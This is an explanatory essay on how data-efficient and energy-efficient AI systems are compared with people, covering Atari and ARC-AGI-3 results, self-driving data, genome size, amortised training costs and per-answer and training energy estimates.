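*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, a program that learned 26 Atari video games from two hours of play each. Before each move, it used its world model to predict the results of several possible actions. It scored above people on 14 of the games. Its median score was 109%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of people who had also practised for two hours. DQN, an earlier program from DeepMind, had needed about 500 times as much play for similar results. Much of the gain came from training the world model to predict what the next screen would look like. Without that training, EfficientZero's median fell to 34%.

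*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) raised the median to 129% and the mean to 243%, and scored above the human level on 15 games. But two games, Breakout and Demon Attack, account for about 40% of that mean. In Private Eye, which requires long exploration before any reward, the program scored about 100 points, compared with a person's 70,000. Knoche attributes such failures mainly to missing priors, because a person can guess from the pictures what to look for.

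Byrnes doubts that machines that use imagined practice can be fairly compared with people. If AlphaZero could learn the rules of a game from 100 real games and simulate the other 40 million, he would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how it learns. People also pay less attention to the world while replaying a memory, so their imagined practice partly replaces real experience. Byrnes accepts that the technique is useful when data are scarce and computation is plentiful. EfficientZero therefore shows that a machine can learn a small game from two hours of real experience, but it doesn't show that the machine learns as a person does.

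Each EfficientZero network learned only one game. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reported a single system that scored 110% of the human level across the same 26 games, after two hours of play on each.

### New games and new skills

A trained model has plenty of prior knowledge, so if that knowledge explained the whole gap, the model should learn further skills quickly. Patel objects that it does not, since developers hire hundreds of experts to teach it each skill. Knoche replies that a trained model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, or learn a programming tool by reading the manual once. It does this during a conversation, without changing its parameters.

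ARC-AGI-3, a set of games released in March 2026, tests how quickly a system can learn something unfamiliar. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed on their first attempt (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A system scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as people did.

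The best verified score by a frontier model rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in September, from a test that cost $26,000 to run. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in December, though only with a special test setup.

Some of the progress came from using the same models differently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history as it played. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games by having two of Anthropic's models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan, much as EMPA did. They used the stronger model to rerun the games that had gone badly and kept the better result. *Tycho* (2026)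 describes another system that writes such programs. One version took 57% as many actions as people on the levels it completed, though another completed four more levels.

These results support Knoche by showing that a broadly trained system can learn an unfamiliar game in about as few actions as a person. They don't refute Patel, because the games are short and knowledge that exists only in a model's notes is different from a lasting skill that the model can use reliably in any later job.

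Learning by updating a network's parameters still seems slower. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on some ARC-AGI-3 games and let it update its parameters after every move in other games. They counted how many times each of 69 rules had to apply before the network could predict its effects with an average accuracy of 70%. It learned half the rules within 36 occurrences and 62% within 100, more than twice as many as any other system they tested. In the EMPA study, people typically touched a deadly object only a few times before they learned to avoid it. The games and measures differ, but people probably still learn rules like these several times faster.

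### Learning to drive

A teenager needs about 20 to 30 hours of practice to learn to drive. Knoche reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves and that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla. Waymo's total is over 300,000 times a teenager's 20 hours, and Tesla's is about 17 million times.

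Sixteen years of childhood, at 16 waking hours a day, add about 93,000 hours to the teenager's experience. Including them reduces the ratios to about 70 for Waymo and 3,600 for Tesla. These figures are rough because a company doesn't necessarily train on every mile its cars drive, and few of a child's hours involve traffic. But childhood doesn't seem to explain the whole gap.

Knoche thinks much of the rest comes from the limited memory of the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has almost 5,000 times as many synapses. A network this small may need far more data than a larger one to drive well, and might never be as reliable. A lack of imagined practice is a less likely explanation, because both companies already train their software in simulators built from learned world models. The companies may also have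 collected more data than they needed to match a newly qualified driver, because they want their cars to be much safer than a new driver.

Byrnes accepts that comparing 30 hours of lessons with all of Waymo's data is unfair, so he proposes a fairer test. A general learning program would get the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, and then 30 hours in a real car. He argues that no known program could learn to drive this way. If one could, he reasons, a company would already have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

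Knoche agrees that some ideas are missing, especially for learning a world model that carries over to new places and tasks. He doubts the approach would be easier, partly because the finished network might not fit in a car. He gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. It would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current computer, and perhaps a few more training techniques of a familiar kind.

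Two years of driving around the clock is about 17,500 hours, which is at least 580 times as long as the teenager's lessons but less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life. If Knoche is right, a machine could learn to drive from a roughly human amount of total experience, though it still wouldn't meet Byrnes's childhood test. A company could check this without waiting for bigger car computers by training a large network in a data centre on two years of driving and testing it in a simulator.

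Evidence from Atari suggests that varied experience would matter. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, trained world models of different sizes on about two hours of recorded play per game. Making a model larger sometimes worsened its predictions when it was trained on only one game, but a single model trained on all 26 games kept improving as its size increased. But the recordings came from expert programs that had practised for hundreds of millions of steps, so the model didn't have to discover good play for itself, whereas a car that learned from its own driving would have to discover how to drive well.

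### What the genome and the senses can explain

As Byrnes and Patel both point out, the genome is too small to hold a trained network. Each of its roughly 3.1 billion base pairs is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record:

3.1 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 775 megabytes.

Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes would be right if each letter of the genome took one byte. A model with 5 trillion parameters, his estimate, takes up 5 terabytes at one byte per parameter, about 6,500 times as much as the genome. Only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. Patel concludes that people must learn most of what they know during their lifetimes.

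However, a useful prior can take up little space. EMPA uses just 14 kinds of interaction to describe what happens when objects touch. The program in Dubey and colleagues' experiment took almost twice as long to learn when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers think this is because its network has a built-in assumption that things that look the same behave the same, which requires no stored knowledge. Curiosity can also be simple to specify. Agent57, a program with a built-in reward for finding new situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a larger Atari collection. So the genome is too small for us to inherit detailed knowledge through it, but we could still inherit useful assumptions and drives.

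People who lack a major sense provide evidence about the other half of Knoche's explanation, children's sensory data. Byrnes believes that more than 99% of this data is visual, yet people who are blind from birth or deafblind are just as intelligent as others, and have difficulty only where the missing sense is directly relevant. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer words than hearing people, and this doesn't limit their general intelligence either.

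This is good evidence that human intelligence does not depend on the enormous volume of data from the eyes. Comparing that volume with a model's training text therefore does little to explain why people learn efficiently. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that experience matters. Knoche estimates that the other senses together might carry about as much information as sight, in which case a blind child would lose only about half the total. Deafblind people receive much less, but they still touch things, move around and learn from other people, and they inherit the same priors as everyone else.

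### Why closing the gap might take more computation

Most of Knoche's remedies use extra computation to learn more from each real example. A program with a world model has to train the model, simulate possible futures and replay old experiences, and writing new documents from old ones also takes computation. Evolution developed people's innate drives over hundreds of millions of years, and developers might need a large search to find good substitutes. Knoche expects that training an AGI would take at least 1,000 times more computation than the best consumer graphics card could supply, though the finished system might run on one.

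This contradicts Byrnes's expectation that a single gaming graphics card would be enough for training. Byrnes replies that he bases that expectation mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does, and only partly on how little data it needs. He accepts that one could consistently describe the brain as an enormous language model that learns efficiently because of its size. He rejects this description partly because people keep learning throughout their lives and because the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

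Knoche's examples also include a method that saves both data and computation. Researchers trained a language model on 160 million tokens of artificial patterns, each generated by a hidden rule, before giving it ordinary text. It then learned up to 1.6 times faster than a model without this preparation, and the patterns prepared it better than web text did, even when the researchers used ten times as much web text. Knoche expects easy improvements like this to run out, after which better sample efficiency will increasingly require more computation. That is plausible for the methods he surveys, but Byrnes is predicting a method that nobody has found yet, and Knoche concedes that he may lack the imagination to see what it could be.

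## The view that human-level performance does not need human-like efficiency

Knoche and Byrnes disagree about how to close the data gap, but others see no need to close it. They expect machines to match people by using far more electricity and practice than any person could, and they think the waste matters only if nobody can afford it. By this reasoning, an AGI could perform at a human level without being human-like, even if machines still learn less efficiently than people.

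### What evolution had to economise on

In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, one reader questioned whether the brain is a sensible standard for engineers, arguing that evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would serve human purposes almost as well, or better. Animals have to find food to power their brains, and the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so a mutation that saves some of that energy is an advantage. Engineers can buy ten times the power if they need it, and aircraft designers never had to match the energy efficiency of birds. The reader concluded that the brain's efficiency is "almost zero evidence" that a transformative AI will be hard to build.

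Cannell replied that energy must matter, because a design that used a billion times a brain's power would be too expensive to train. The reader answered that a machine that consumed enough cheese would also be unaffordable, yet nobody forecasts AI from the price of cheese. The useful question is whether energy will run short before something else does. The two disagreed less about this than they first thought, since both accepted that needing a hundred or a thousand times a brain's power would not stop anyone.

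This reply removes a reason for pessimism, but it doesn't show that a crude design for general intelligence exists. It is also stronger for energy than for data, which the reader thought was the only kind of efficiency that might matter. Perhaps evolution made animals learn quickly because repeating a mistake, such as getting bitten by a snake, could kill them. A model trained in simulation doesn't face that danger, so its developer can let it learn slowly. But slow learning won't be enough if the model's job requires quick learning, just as a design that needs a runway won't work for an aircraft that has to land on a branch.

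### Paying for training once

Patel's case for tolerating slow learning is about cost. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he imagines someone with a learning disability who has to read every public repository on GitHub, the main website for sharing program code, before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would pay to train this person, who would reach retirement age early in the course and could only ever work on one project at a time. A company can put a model through the same reading in one training run and then use as many copies as it has chips for. What the model learns, Patel writes, "can be amortized across billions of sessions". In other words,

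cost of one session = (cost of training ÷ number of sessions) + cost of running the session.

A gigawatt of AI computing costs about $12 billion a year, so three months of training at that scale costs about $3 billion. Spread over a billion sessions, this adds $3 to each, and over ten billion it adds 30 cents. Practice can be spread across copies of a model in the same way. Knoche estimates that AlphaStar played StarCraft for 13,300 years, which would be less than five days per copy if divided among a million copies. People can't pool their practice like this, so each has to start from the beginning.

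The saving depends on how often customers use the skill. Suppose adding one skill to a model costs $5 million in experts' time and computing. That is 50 cents per use if customers use it ten million times, but $10,000 per use if they use it 500 times, and most of them would then do better to hire someone. Patel makes the argument only for the common tasks of software engineers, analysts and accountants. Companies also have to pay part of the cost again when they replace their models, which they do every few months, though they can reuse the practice tasks and marking schemes.

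Lambert, replying to Patel's essay in June 2026, went further and objected to the preoccupation with sample efficiency. He thinks it directs attention to the weaknesses of present systems, when it is their strengths that will change the world. He wrote that solving sample efficiency would be great, but that forecasting it means guessing when a scientific breakthrough will happen, whereas the leading companies are certain to make further progress on their current path. He also thinks that looking to human intelligence for guidance ignores the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods which exploit more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human ideas about how thinking works.

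Lambert is right that nobody can schedule a breakthrough, but it is less clear that the bitter lesson supports his view. Hiring hundreds of experts to teach a model each skill is the kind of hand-crafting that Sutton warned against, and a program that learned new skills from experience would be a more general method.

### The electricity bill, and the chips

Running a 20-watt brain for an hour on mains electricity would cost about a seventh of a cent. Cannell estimates that energy is only about 0.1% of what a human worker costs, so a machine can use much more energy than a person before its electricity costs more than a wage. But he thought that an AGI 10,000 times less energy-efficient than people would not be viable. A machine using 10,000 times a brain's power would draw 200 kilowatts, and at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour

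200 kW × $0.07 = $14 an hour.

In a LessWrong discussion, a contributor dismissed the energy gap because even at 10,000 times a brain's power, the electricity would cost less than the local minimum wage, $14.25 an hour in Massachusetts. The contributor assumed a 12-watt brain and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Another reader repeated the calculation using 20 watts and about 9 cents, the cheapest American rate at the time, and got $18 an hour. Space in a commercial data centre, with cooling and backup power, came to about 40 cents per kilowatt-hour. The contributor then reduced the claim to 1,000 times a brain's power.

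Electricity is also a small part of the cost of AI computing. A gigawatt of AI computing costs $12 billion a year, or about $1.37 per kilowatt-hour used, which is nearly twenty times an electricity price of 7 cents.

| Cost per kilowatt-hour | Machine using 1,000 times a brain's power (20 kW) | Machine using 10,000 times (200 kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 cents (cheap electricity) | $1.40 an hour | $14 an hour |
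| 20 cents (expensive electricity) | $4 an hour | $40 an hour |
| 40 cents (with cooling and backup power) | $8 an hour | $80 an hour |
| $1.37 (with the chips) | $27 an hour | $274 an hour |

Including the cost of its chips, a machine that works at human speed can use only about 500 times as much power as a brain before it costs more per hour than the Massachusetts minimum wage. To compete with a professional who costs $100 an hour, it could use about 3,600 times as much power as a brain. A machine that took ten hours to do one hour's work could use only a tenth as much power in either case.

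Cannell's forecast is well inside these limits. He estimated that power and cooling for his one-kilowatt agent would cost about $2,000 a year, and that renting the hardware, including electricity, would cost $5,000 to $20,000 a year. He thought the agent would therefore have little or no cost advantage over low-paid manual workers but would be perhaps ten times cheaper than a programmer or researcher. He added that if such an AGI appeared suddenly, demand would push up the price of processors until much of the advantage disappeared.

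Electricity supply also limits how many machines could run. The world generates less than 5 terawatts, enough for at most 25 million machines of 200 kilowatts each, with nothing left for other uses. So an efficiency gap of 10,000 times would allow some very valuable machines, but not enough to replace most of the world's workers.

Present systems cost far less to use than the 200-kilowatt machine, partly because many users share the same hardware. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for its newest model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At that price $14 buys 350,000 tokens, much more than anyone can write in an hour. Long jobs cost more than this because the customer also pays $8 per million tokens the model reads.

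### What wasteful learners had done by late 2026

In mathematics, AI systems that learn inefficiently can already do more than most experts. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, in addition to solving the 32 prominent problems that djbinder counted. Byrnes had cited the hypothesis as an unsolved problem only the year before. According to djbinder, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. This is evidence against the suspicion that computers do well in mathematics by searching for counterexamples, where effort matters more than insight.

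Some of the other achievements are closer to ordinary technical work. Anthropic reports that in tests its new model produced its own designs for three electronic devices that worked, answered two unsolved questions about black holes, and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

The Remote Labor Index tests paid work more directly. It gives AI agents real freelance projects from many sectors and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, and its successor Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November. Part of this rise came from better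 scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, which the Center for AI Safety gave the newer models.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model fails half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026), METR reports that this time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

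A developer can make a model much better at long tasks by training it more on familiar steps, without improving how much it learns from each example. If a model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it completes a 5-step task 77% of the time and a 50-step task only 8% of the time. If more training raised its reliability to 99% per step, it would complete the 5-step task 95% of the time and the 50-step task 61% of the time.

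### Where preparation in advance runs out

The same results also show how far models fall short of human-level performance. On the Remote Labor Index, the best model still did worse than a professional on almost six projects in ten. A time horizon of 27 hours means the model fails half the tasks of that length, which is tolerable only if someone can easily tell the failures from the successes.

In June, Patel (2025) argued that some jobs, such as those of bank tellers and travel agents, were predictable enough for older technology to take over much of the work. As an example of less predictable work, Patel describes a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. A developer could train a program to recognise macrophages on slides prepared in this laboratory's own way, but the biologist will soon have another small task that is just as specific.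 The biologist learns each task by doing it, whereas a developer who needs two weeks of custom training for each one will fall further behind if a new one comes up every day.

Patel concluded from this that if the companies' models will soon learn on the job, there is little point in building in skills such as using a spreadsheet or a web browser now, and if they won't, AGI is not close. The first claim is too strong, because a company can make money from built-in skills for years before anyone finds a better way for models to learn. The second claim depends on how much work resembles the biologist's.

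Some researchers expected the problem to be solved by now. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who predicted that *continual learning*, the ability to keep acquiring skills after training has ended, would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. There has been some progress, since a model that keeps notes can now master an unfamiliar game. But in late November 2026 even Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, one of the most bullish forecasters, still listed inefficient use of data among the limitations of current systems.

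Kokotajlo was speaking on a podcast with Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked both for their predictions for 2027. Erdil expects that AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. An ordinary teenager could do both, so these forecasts are a fair indication of what AI still could not do at the end of 2026. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

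Robots also weaken the argument that energy hardly matters, because a robot has to carry its power supply. A 2-kilowatt-hour battery would run a 1-kilowatt computer for two hours, even if the robot never moved, and a 20-watt brain for 100 hours. A robot can send its data to a computer elsewhere, but then it depends on a fast and reliable connection. The shortage of data is harder to avoid, because nobody had a reason to record people's movements at work the way programmers store their code. Where privacy or rarity prevents recording, as with Bouchard's therapists, spreading the cost of training over more users doesn't supply the missing examples.

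People still disagree about why models struggle with long and unfamiliar projects. In a LessWrong discussion, one participant blamed training, because developers had mostly given models short tasks and never asked them to adapt over several days. The participant compared this to teaching philosophy students who had written only three-paragraph essays and struggled with longer ones. Another replied that people trained only on eight-hour projects would probably work out how to complete a year-long one, learning only from the project itself. The growth in METR's time horizons fits the training explanation, because developers can train models on longer tasks and have done so. It doesn't rule out the objection, because METR's longest tasks take only a few days of work.

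People are slow to change fields too. An essay in the newsletter Wyclif's Dust notes that they spend years specialising, and doubts that a trader could move easily between two hedge funds with different approaches. It predicts that AI will master one area of expertise after another in a "slow grind", even if AI's basic reasoning is superhuman. It also suggests separating "cognitive AGI", which reasons and learns as well as a person, from "economic AGI". This weakens the contrast between people and machines, because a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would still need years to become a good surgeon. Machines would still have an advantage, because a trained machine could be copied and only the first would need those years.

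### An AGI that learns slowly

An AGI could also fall between a system confined to its training and one that learns like a person. In the discussion of *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, Vladimir Nesov predicts that scaling language models from about ten trillion parameters to a quadrillion (10¹⁵) will probably produce AGI at some point, even without a better way to learn. He expects it to be a "hobbled kind of AGI that's slow at learning deep skills". He thinks the hardware for quadrillion-parameter models will be widely available in three to five years.

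Nesov relies on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises tasks whose answers a computer can check. Pretraining gives a model some knowledge of almost everything, and instructions or examples in a conversation can teach it a little more. But nobody could turn a model into a chess grandmaster by explaining the game in a prompt. Deep skills of that kind take practice, and practice takes a great many tasks. Suppose a model attempts each task 16 times and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt:

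16 × 20,000 = 320,000 tokens per task.

Three months of computing on a gigawatt costs about $3 billion. At $10 per million tokens, that would buy 300 trillion tokens, enough for almost a billion tasks. People could never write that many, so models would have to invent most of them. A model that could do this for any job would be general, though its way of learning would be laborious. If a government rewrote its tax code, for example, an accountant might read the changes and adjust within a week, while the model might generate 100,000 practice returns and train on them for a month. Every copy of the model would then know the new rules.

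This would work much less well where computers can't check the answers, as in therapy or much of management. Nesov's forecast is also an extrapolation, since nobody has trained a model anywhere near a quadrillion parameters. But it does show that Patel's dilemma is incomplete, because a machine could take over most existing work and still need months to learn each new field. Such a machine would be good enough for employers but would not meet Chollet's standard for intelligence.

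Nesov expects that such an AGI would not quickly lead to superintelligence, because it would be slow to learn the deep skills that new research requires. Kokotajlo expects its data inefficiency to "melt away" once AI systems have fully automated AI research, which he thinks is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. Another LessWrong contributor estimates that machines would exceed people at everything, including quick learning, between three months and four years after full automation.

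They disagree about whether a slow learner can discover a fast way to learn. Nesov accepts that someone could invent a better method at any time, and that companies could then apply it to their largest models within a year, as they did with verifiable rewards during 2025. But he knows of no prototype that only needs to be scaled up, so he thinks superintelligence may be far away even if a slow-learning AGI is near.

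## How large the energy gap is

The size of the energy gap between AI and the brain depends enormously on how it is measured. *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, a column in The Transmitter by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, estimates that a live conversation with ChatGPT uses at least 100 times the power of a whole brain. But the chips behind ChatGPT answer many people at once, so their power draw doesn't show how much energy one answer takes. Per operation, the brain is perhaps fifty times as efficient as the chips of 2026, but it may be no more efficient at all. Per task, a chatbot often uses less energy than a person. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of times more energy than a person uses to learn, though the gap is smaller when that energy is divided among a model's many users.

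### Energy per operation

Carlsmith's central estimate implies that a brain running on 20 watts performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, and his main range implies between 5 × 10¹¹ and 5 × 10¹⁵.

The number of operations a chip can perform per joule depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, but it needs smaller circuits and less traffic with memory, so a chip can process more of them per joule. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) lists peak rates for Nvidia's processors. The B200 of 2024 reaches about 4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at 16 bits, and the R200 of 2026 reaches about 2.5 × 10¹³ at 4 bits (5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on about 2 kilowatts). Both are Nvidia's figures for networks with many zeros, and they include operations that the chip skips. In practice, chips also wait for data and need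 cooling, so Sharma takes 10¹² FLOP per joule as a realistic rate for AI work in 2026.

| Chip and precision | FLOP per joule | Brain's advantage, central estimate | Brain's advantage, full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, 16-bit, peak | 4 × 10¹² | 13 times | 0.1 to 1,300 times |
| R200, 4-bit, peak | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 2 times | 0.02 to 200 times |
| Realistic rate in 2026 | 10¹² | 50 times | 0.5 to 5,000 times |

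A number below 1 means that the chip is more efficient. Sharma estimates that the brain is 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient, but only because he assumes 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain, which leaves out the lower half of Carlsmith's range.

*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review from Argonne National Laboratory, counts one operation each time a spike reaches a synapse. If neurons fire 0.7 times a second on average, the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey cited by the review fall below even the lower figure, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or pass it. Comparing the brain with these low-precision chips may be fair, since synapses seem to store only about 5 bits each. The uncertainty about how many operations a spike is worth is still far larger than any difference between chips.

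### Energy per answer

Comparing energy per task avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowing what counts as a brain operation. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Google reports that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimates that a typical ChatGPT query uses 0.3 watt-hours, a tenth of an older figure, and describes its own estimate as relatively pessimistic. A brain uses 0.3 watt-hours in 54 seconds.

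Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates and concluded that most of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study counts. For example, Google's figure drops to 0.10 watt-hours if one leaves out idle machines, cooling and everything in the server except the AI chips. After Bahi made the estimates comparable, five independent ones for ordinary chatbot answers fell between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours.

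Harder questions take much more energy because reasoning models write out long workings before they answer. Bahi's central figure for one such answer is 4.7 watt-hours, with a range of 1.1 to 34. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites a figure near the top of that range, 33.8 watt-hours, for a GPT-5 prompt with 10,000 input tokens, 1,500 output tokens and a high reasoning setting.

Agents use even more energy. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each of his 1,138 instructions led to about 12 model calls that processed 2.9 million tokens in total, which he estimates took 150 watt-hours. Averaged over every hour of the eight weeks, his agents drew 125 watts, more than his body did.

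Only 0.4% of those tokens were text the model wrote, while about 96% came from the agent rereading its own notes and files at every step. Developers save the results of earlier reading so that rereading takes less computation, but they have not published how much energy this saves. Hausfather assumed that a reread token takes 10% of the energy of a new one. His estimates ranged from 60 to 290 watt-hours per instruction when he varied this share between 1% and 25% and used other published methods. Usage varies even more. Couch (2026) estimated in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* that a median Claude Code session used 41 watt-hours, whereas Hausfather's used about 600 because it processed about 17 times as many tokens.

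*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports direct measurements because its agents ran on the researchers' own machines. The median run used 17 watt-hours when the agent repaired a faulty simulation, and up to 98 when it built one. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) estimates that agents used much more, 6 to 116 kilowatt-hours, to design an ammonia plant over 63 sessions. Most of that range also comes from uncertainty about how much energy rereading uses.

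The table below shows how long a person could work on the same energy, counting either a 20-watt brain alone or the whole body at about 100 watts plus a 50-watt laptop.

| AI task | Energy | Brain alone could work for | Person with laptop could work for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini prompt | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |
| GPT-5, long prompt, high reasoning | 33.8 Wh | 1.7 hours | 14 minutes |
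| One instruction to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1 hour |
| Design of an ammonia plant | 6–116 kWh | 300–5,800 hours | 40–770 hours |

If a person would need longer than this, the agent uses less energy. An instruction that saves a programmer a day's work takes about as much energy as the programmer's brain would have used, and an eighth of what the programmer and laptop would have used together. If it saves only ten minutes, the agent uses six times as much as the programmer and laptop. Hausfather did not estimate how long his tasks would have taken by hand, so we can't tell from his figures which case is typical. Failures also raise the energy used per success. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, or 300 watt-hours, for each success.

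### One email, by hand and by chatbot

For language alone, Olin-Ammentorp compares energy per word. People converse at about 200 words a minute, so the brain uses

20 watts × 60 seconds ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word.

He found that 12 openly available language models generally used less than this when running on Nvidia chips. Those measurements leave out cooling and the rest of the data centre. For larger models, *ChemE-as-Code* cites a figure that includes both, 0.31 watt-hours for a 300-token answer. That is 5 to 7 joules per word, depending on how many tokens make up a word, and a person talking uses about the same.

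But most people write much more slowly than they talk. Suppose a clerk takes 15 minutes to write a 300-word email to a customer about a late order. In that time, the clerk's brain uses 5 watt-hours, the whole body uses 25, and the body and laptop together use 37.5. A chatbot could write the email for about 0.34 watt-hours, Bahi's central figure for a short answer. That is about 1/15 of what the brain uses and 1/110 of what the body and laptop use together. A reasoning model would use 4.7 watt-hours, almost as much as the brain.

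Using the chatbot also takes some of the clerk's time, however. If the clerk spends two minutes describing the problem and two minutes checking the draft, those four minutes add 10 watt-hours. The total is then 10.3 watt-hours, still less than a third of 37.5, but the model accounts for only 3% of it.

This assumes the two emails are equally good. The chatbot's draft will probably have fewer spelling mistakes, but it won't take into account that this customer complained last month unless the clerk mentions it, and it may include a refund the company doesn't offer. If the clerk needs another ten minutes to fix these problems, the total rises to 35 watt-hours and almost all the saving disappears.

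The chatbot also wouldn't reduce the clerk's own energy use. Toyoizumi and colleagues point out that a brain's energy use is remarkably stable whatever the person is doing. The clerk's brain would have used nearly the same 5 watt-hours while staring out of the window, so the chatbot's electricity adds to the total. Counting those 5 watt-hours toward the email is reasonable for measuring how efficiently a brain works, but not for estimating how much energy a company would save.

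A LessWrong contributor traced the energy back to sunlight and argued that the brain's advantage over a supercomputer disappears, because crops capture sunlight hundreds of times less efficiently than solar panels do. A reader objected that nobody counts the inefficiency of solar panels against a computer chip, so the gut's inefficiency shouldn't count against the brain. The reader is right if the question is how efficiently brains compute. Starting from sunlight matters only when deciding how to use land or fuel.

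In the Turing test, an interrogator questions hidden players and tries to tell a machine from a person. Winchell (2025), in *Can machines think efficiently?*, proposes also showing the interrogator how much energy each player used for each answer. A person might take half a minute to add 34,957 and 70,764, while a calculator would answer at once using almost no energy. Winchell expects AGI to eventually become at least as energy-efficient as people on most tasks.

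He admits that the meter his test needs does not exist. Even if it did, Toyoizumi and colleagues' observation suggests that it would mostly measure how long a person took, since a brain running at nearly constant power uses energy in proportion to time. The test would also detect a machine that used too little energy as easily as one that used too much. It could help to identify machines, but it would not show whether intelligence requires efficiency.

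### Training a model and raising a person

Learning is where the gap looks largest. From birth to the age of 20, a brain uses

20 watts × 20 years × 8,766 hours per year ≈ 3.5 megawatt-hours,

and the whole body about 17.5.

Zador and colleagues put the energy for training a frontier model at 50 gigawatt-hours, but the largest runs probably take several times more. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) writes that the final training run of xAI's Grok 4 used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans does in a year. The average American uses about 78 megawatt-hours a year across all fuels, which implies about 310 gigawatt-hours for the run. Counting only the town's electricity would give about 50 gigawatt-hours, but xAI's chips would then have needed nearly twice their peak 16-bit efficiency to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI attributes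 to the run.

Sharma's realistic rate of 10¹² FLOP per joule makes it possible to estimate two other runs from their computation.

| Training run | Energy | Equivalent number of brains raised to 20 | Equivalent number of whole people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pretraining | about 3 GWh (calculated) | 800 | 160 |
| Frontier model, according to Zador and colleagues | 50 GWh | 14,000 | 2,900 |
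| Grok 4, final run | about 310 GWh (inferred) | 89,000 | 18,000 |
| Largest models of 2026, pretraining | about 360 GWh (calculated from a guess) | 100,000 | 21,000 |

Olin-Ammentorp calculates that training a small model, with 10 billion parameters, takes about as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years at 100 watts. Such a model can hold a conversation, but it is far less capable than the systems that now solve open problems in mathematics.

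According to Ostrovsky, final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of the computing that OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, used for research and development. The rest went to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models. If the same was true of xAI, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,200 gigawatt-hours.

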